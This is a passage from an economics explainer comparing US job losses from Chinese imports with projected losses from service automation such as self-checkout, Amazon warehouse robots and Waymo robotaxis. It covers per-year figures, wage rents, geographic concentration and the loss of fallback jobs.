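The estimate of 3.3 jobs lost per robot does not apply to other machines. Amazon has more than a million robots worldwide, so at that rate they would have eliminated over three million jobs, far more than the company's workforce. Most of Amazon's robots carry shelves, while the robots in Acemoglu and Restrepo's data weld, paint, assemble and handle materials, and 38 percent of them are in the car industry.

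### Three yearly figures that measure different things

Dividing each total job loss by the number of years it covers gives a rough comparison. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupations with the largest job declines* ranks cashiers first, with a projected loss of 200,600 jobs by 2035.

| | Total | Period | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs lost to Chinese imports | 2.0–2.4 million | 1999–2011 | 165,000–200,000 |
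| Projected decline in cashier jobs | 200,600 | 2025–35 | 20,000 |
| Hires Amazon plans to avoid | 600,000 | 2025–33 | 75,000 |

On these numbers, the China shock was about ten times as large as the cashier decline and more than twice as large as Amazon's plan. But the figures measure different things. The China figure is an estimate of how many more jobs the economy would have had if imports had stopped growing. The cashier figure is the projected change in one occupation from all causes, including online shopping. The Amazon figure is the difference between two possible future workforces at one company, which would keep at least as many workers as it has now in either case.

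The projected decline in cashier jobs should be compared with the total change in manufacturing employment, which fell from 17.2 million in 1999 to 11.4 million in 2011. Manufacturing lost an average of 483,000 jobs a year, 24 times the projected annual decline for cashiers. It lost 34 percent of its jobs in twelve years, whereas cashier employment is projected to fall 6.5 percent in ten.

The best comparison for Amazon's figure is the direct effect of Chinese imports on employment in the industries that competed with them. Both figures compare employment with what it would have been otherwise, and both leave out effects on suppliers and local spending. Amazon's figure is larger, at 75,000 jobs a year compared with 47,000 for imports. However, the import figure is an estimate of past losses, while Amazon's is an internal target that depends on sales doubling and robots improving.

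The figures also rest on different assumptions about displaced workers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes full employment in 2035, so its projections offset the lost cashier jobs with jobs in other occupations. The local China estimate allows for people staying out of work. It would therefore make little sense to add the cashier and Amazon figures into a total for "automation".

### How the jobs and places differ

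The table compares the manufacturing jobs lost to Chinese imports with the service jobs that machines now threaten. The entries on tenure, age, sex and unions are broad descriptions, and individual employers differ a lot.

| | Manufacturing and imports | Service automation |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs per year | 47,000 directly, 165,000–200,000 in all | 20,000 cashier jobs (projected), 75,000 avoided hires at Amazon (planned) |
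| Geographic concentration | High, in areas that made the same goods as China | Low for cashiers, higher for warehouses and robotaxis |
| Pay compared with next-best job | Often well above it | Close to it for cashiers, above it for many Amazon workers |
| Job tenure | Often many years | Usually short, but long for some drivers and cashiers |
| Age and sex | Mostly men, many in mid-career | Many women and young people among cashiers, mostly men among drivers |
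| Union coverage | Higher than in most private industries | Low, except at some supermarket chains |
| Local suppliers | Lose orders when a factory shrinks | Mostly keep their orders |
| Does the work's output stay local? | No, production moves abroad | Yes, the store or taxi service remains |

The gap between a job's pay and what the worker could earn elsewhere affects the productivity gains from automation as well as the size of the worker's loss. In *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025) call this gap a rent and show that automation tends to hit jobs where it is large. Suppose a factory worker earns $30 an hour and could earn $20 elsewhere. A machine that does the same work for $25 an hour saves the company $5. But the economy spends $25 on the machine to free an hour of labor worth $20, so it loses $5. Using American data from 1980 to 2016, they estimate that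 such losses offset 60 to 90 percent of the productivity gains from automation.

A cashier who earns $16 an hour and could earn $15 elsewhere has a rent of only $1 an hour, so neither the worker nor the economy can lose as much in this way. Some warehouse workers have more to lose. Ordinary workers at Amazon's Shreveport building start at $19.50 an hour. If one of them lost that job and became a cashier at the national median wage of $15.81, they would earn $3.69 an hour less, or about $7,700 less over a year of full-time work.

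Workers with long tenure lose more income in a layoff because their skills, seniority and contacts are worth less to another employer. Autor and colleagues cite earlier research in which workers who lost jobs in mass layoffs tended to have permanently lower earnings. Factory closures caused much of the job loss from Chinese imports. Supermarkets and warehouses can mostly cut jobs by not replacing workers who leave, but a cashier with twenty years at the same store or a full-time driver with a car loan could have losses closer to a factory worker's.

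Union contracts can protect current workers from layoffs, as at one supermarket chain with self-checkout, but they do less for people the chain would otherwise have hired. Most app drivers have no such contract.

Supplier losses roughly doubled the effect of imports within manufacturing. Self-checkout should have almost no such effect, because the store sells the same groceries. Service automation can still reduce local spending. A Waymo car does the work of about 1.7 full-time drivers, who would together earn roughly $71,600 a year at the median taxi wage. The example car requires $17,200 of depot labor a year. If every passenger would otherwise have used a human driver, local pay falls by about $54,000 a year per car. Waymo has charged more than Uber, so its passengers don't yet have savings from cheaper fares to spend in local shops.

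### Does automation make employers choosier?

Another difference may lie in how workers find jobs. *Automation, Globalisation, and Vanishing Jobs*, by Faia, Laffitte and colleagues, argues that automation makes companies and workers more selective about whom they match with, while offshoring makes them less so. A complicated machine is most valuable when its operator knows that particular model, so companies wait for workers with the right skills, and those workers wait for the right company. The resulting matches are better and pay more, but fewer people have jobs at any given time.

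Offshoring lets a company split a job into parts and send some of them abroad. A worker who could not do the whole job well may do the remaining part well enough, so the company can be less selective and hire more easily. Faia and colleagues tested this with data on 92 occupations in 13 European countries from 1995 to 2010. They used each occupation's concentration in particular industries as a sign of selectivity. Concentration rose in the occupations that were easiest to automate and fell in industries that were easy to offshore. Higher concentration was associated with lower employment.

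This does not mean that offshoring creates jobs overall, since people at home no longer do the work sent abroad. In the model, employment first rises and then falls as offshoring increases, and automation has the same pattern. The China studies measured the combined effect, so the two sets of findings are compatible.

The argument seems more relevant to robot technicians than to cashiers or drivers. A new cashier needs only short training, so a store gains little by waiting for a perfect match. Faia and colleagues also found that routine occupations lost hours mainly where the work was easy to offshore. Hours had no clear relationship with how routine a job was when the work was hard to offshore, as taxi driving and checkout work are. But their data predate robotaxis and touch-sensitive warehouse robots.

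### Do dispersed losses do less harm?

Cashiers work almost everywhere, so their job losses are much more spread out than those in manufacturing. At the projected national rate, an area with 100,000 working-age people and 75,000 jobs would lose about 88 cashier jobs over ten years, or nine a year. Between 2000 and 2007, an area of that size that was highly exposed to Chinese imports lost about 650 more manufacturing jobs than a lightly exposed one, or 93 more a year.

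Under the wage formula, dispersed job losses do not necessarily do less harm than concentrated ones. If 1,000 jobs disappear from a town with 20,000, demand for labor falls by 5 percent. With the elasticities used earlier (2 for supply and 0.5 for demand), pay falls by 2 percent. If the same 1,000 losses are spread over 50 such towns, pay falls by only 0.04 percent in each, but the cut affects fifty times as many workers, so the total loss of pay is the same.

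Spreading job losses across many places reduces the total harm only if a large local loss does more damage per job than a small one. It probably does, because a town that loses its main factory also loses tax revenue and may have to cut public services, which makes it less attractive to new employers. Displaced factory workers rarely moved away, so hundreds of people had to look for work in the same weak market. A cashier who loses a job in a town with a healthy economy can apply to dozens of other employers without moving.

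The main China estimates are based on the assumption that each additional $1,000 of imports per worker does the same damage, so they don't test whether the effect per job was larger in the hardest-hit areas. The case of telephone operators offers some support for this idea, since other employers seem to have replaced the lost jobs except where the Depression was most severe.

Dispersed losses are probably easier on towns, but they may be no easier on the individuals who can't find similar work. They can be worse in one respect, because they are easier to overlook. Workers who lost jobs to Chinese imports could apply for Trade Adjustment Assistance, which stopped accepting new groups of workers in July 2022. The program never covered people who weren't hired by a supermarket because of self-checkout.

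Job losses from robotaxis are fairly concentrated, since Waymo operates in only 15 metropolitan areas. But those are mostly large cities with many kinds of employers, so drivers there should have more job options than workers in a factory town.

### Do people lose more when fallback jobs disappear?

A fallback job is one that people can get quickly when they lose a better one. Retail was among the industries that grew in the areas hit by Chinese imports, and many former factory workers who found other work had to accept lower pay. Robohub's *How many jobs do robots really replace?* notes that factory workers displaced by robots also had few other good options. If machines had been eliminating service jobs at the same time, these workers would have had even fewer jobs to fall back on.

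A laid-off cashier usually loses less than a laid-off factory worker, because a cashier's pay is closer to what similar jobs offer. The larger loss may fall on people who never worked as cashiers. Suppose a laid-off factory worker looks only for cashier jobs that pay $16 an hour, and would normally find one in three months. If the number of openings falls by half, the search takes six months.

| Yearly decline in cashier jobs | Openings left unfilled | Length of search | Extra pay lost |
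|---|---|---|---|
| About 20,000 (projected) | 4% | 3.1 months | $350 |
| About 155,000 (5 percent of jobs) | 30% | 4.3 months | $3,600 |

At the projected rate of decline, these jobs remain nearly as good a fallback, and people can apply for other jobs too. The harm becomes serious if cashier, warehouse and driving jobs all decline quickly. People who lose one of these jobs would then compete for fewer of the others, and employers could offer every applicant less.

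In both China and the United States, people have turned to ride-hailing after losing other jobs. App drivers can choose their hours, so they can earn some income while they look for a regular job. This is harder to do when working shifts at a robotaxi depot.

No one has directly measured how much the loss of fallback jobs hurts displaced workers. The best test would compare the earnings, over several years, of people laid off from similar factories in areas where service automation had advanced at different speeds. A recession would be the hardest test, because the most people would need fallback jobs when supermarkets and warehouses were least likely to hire.
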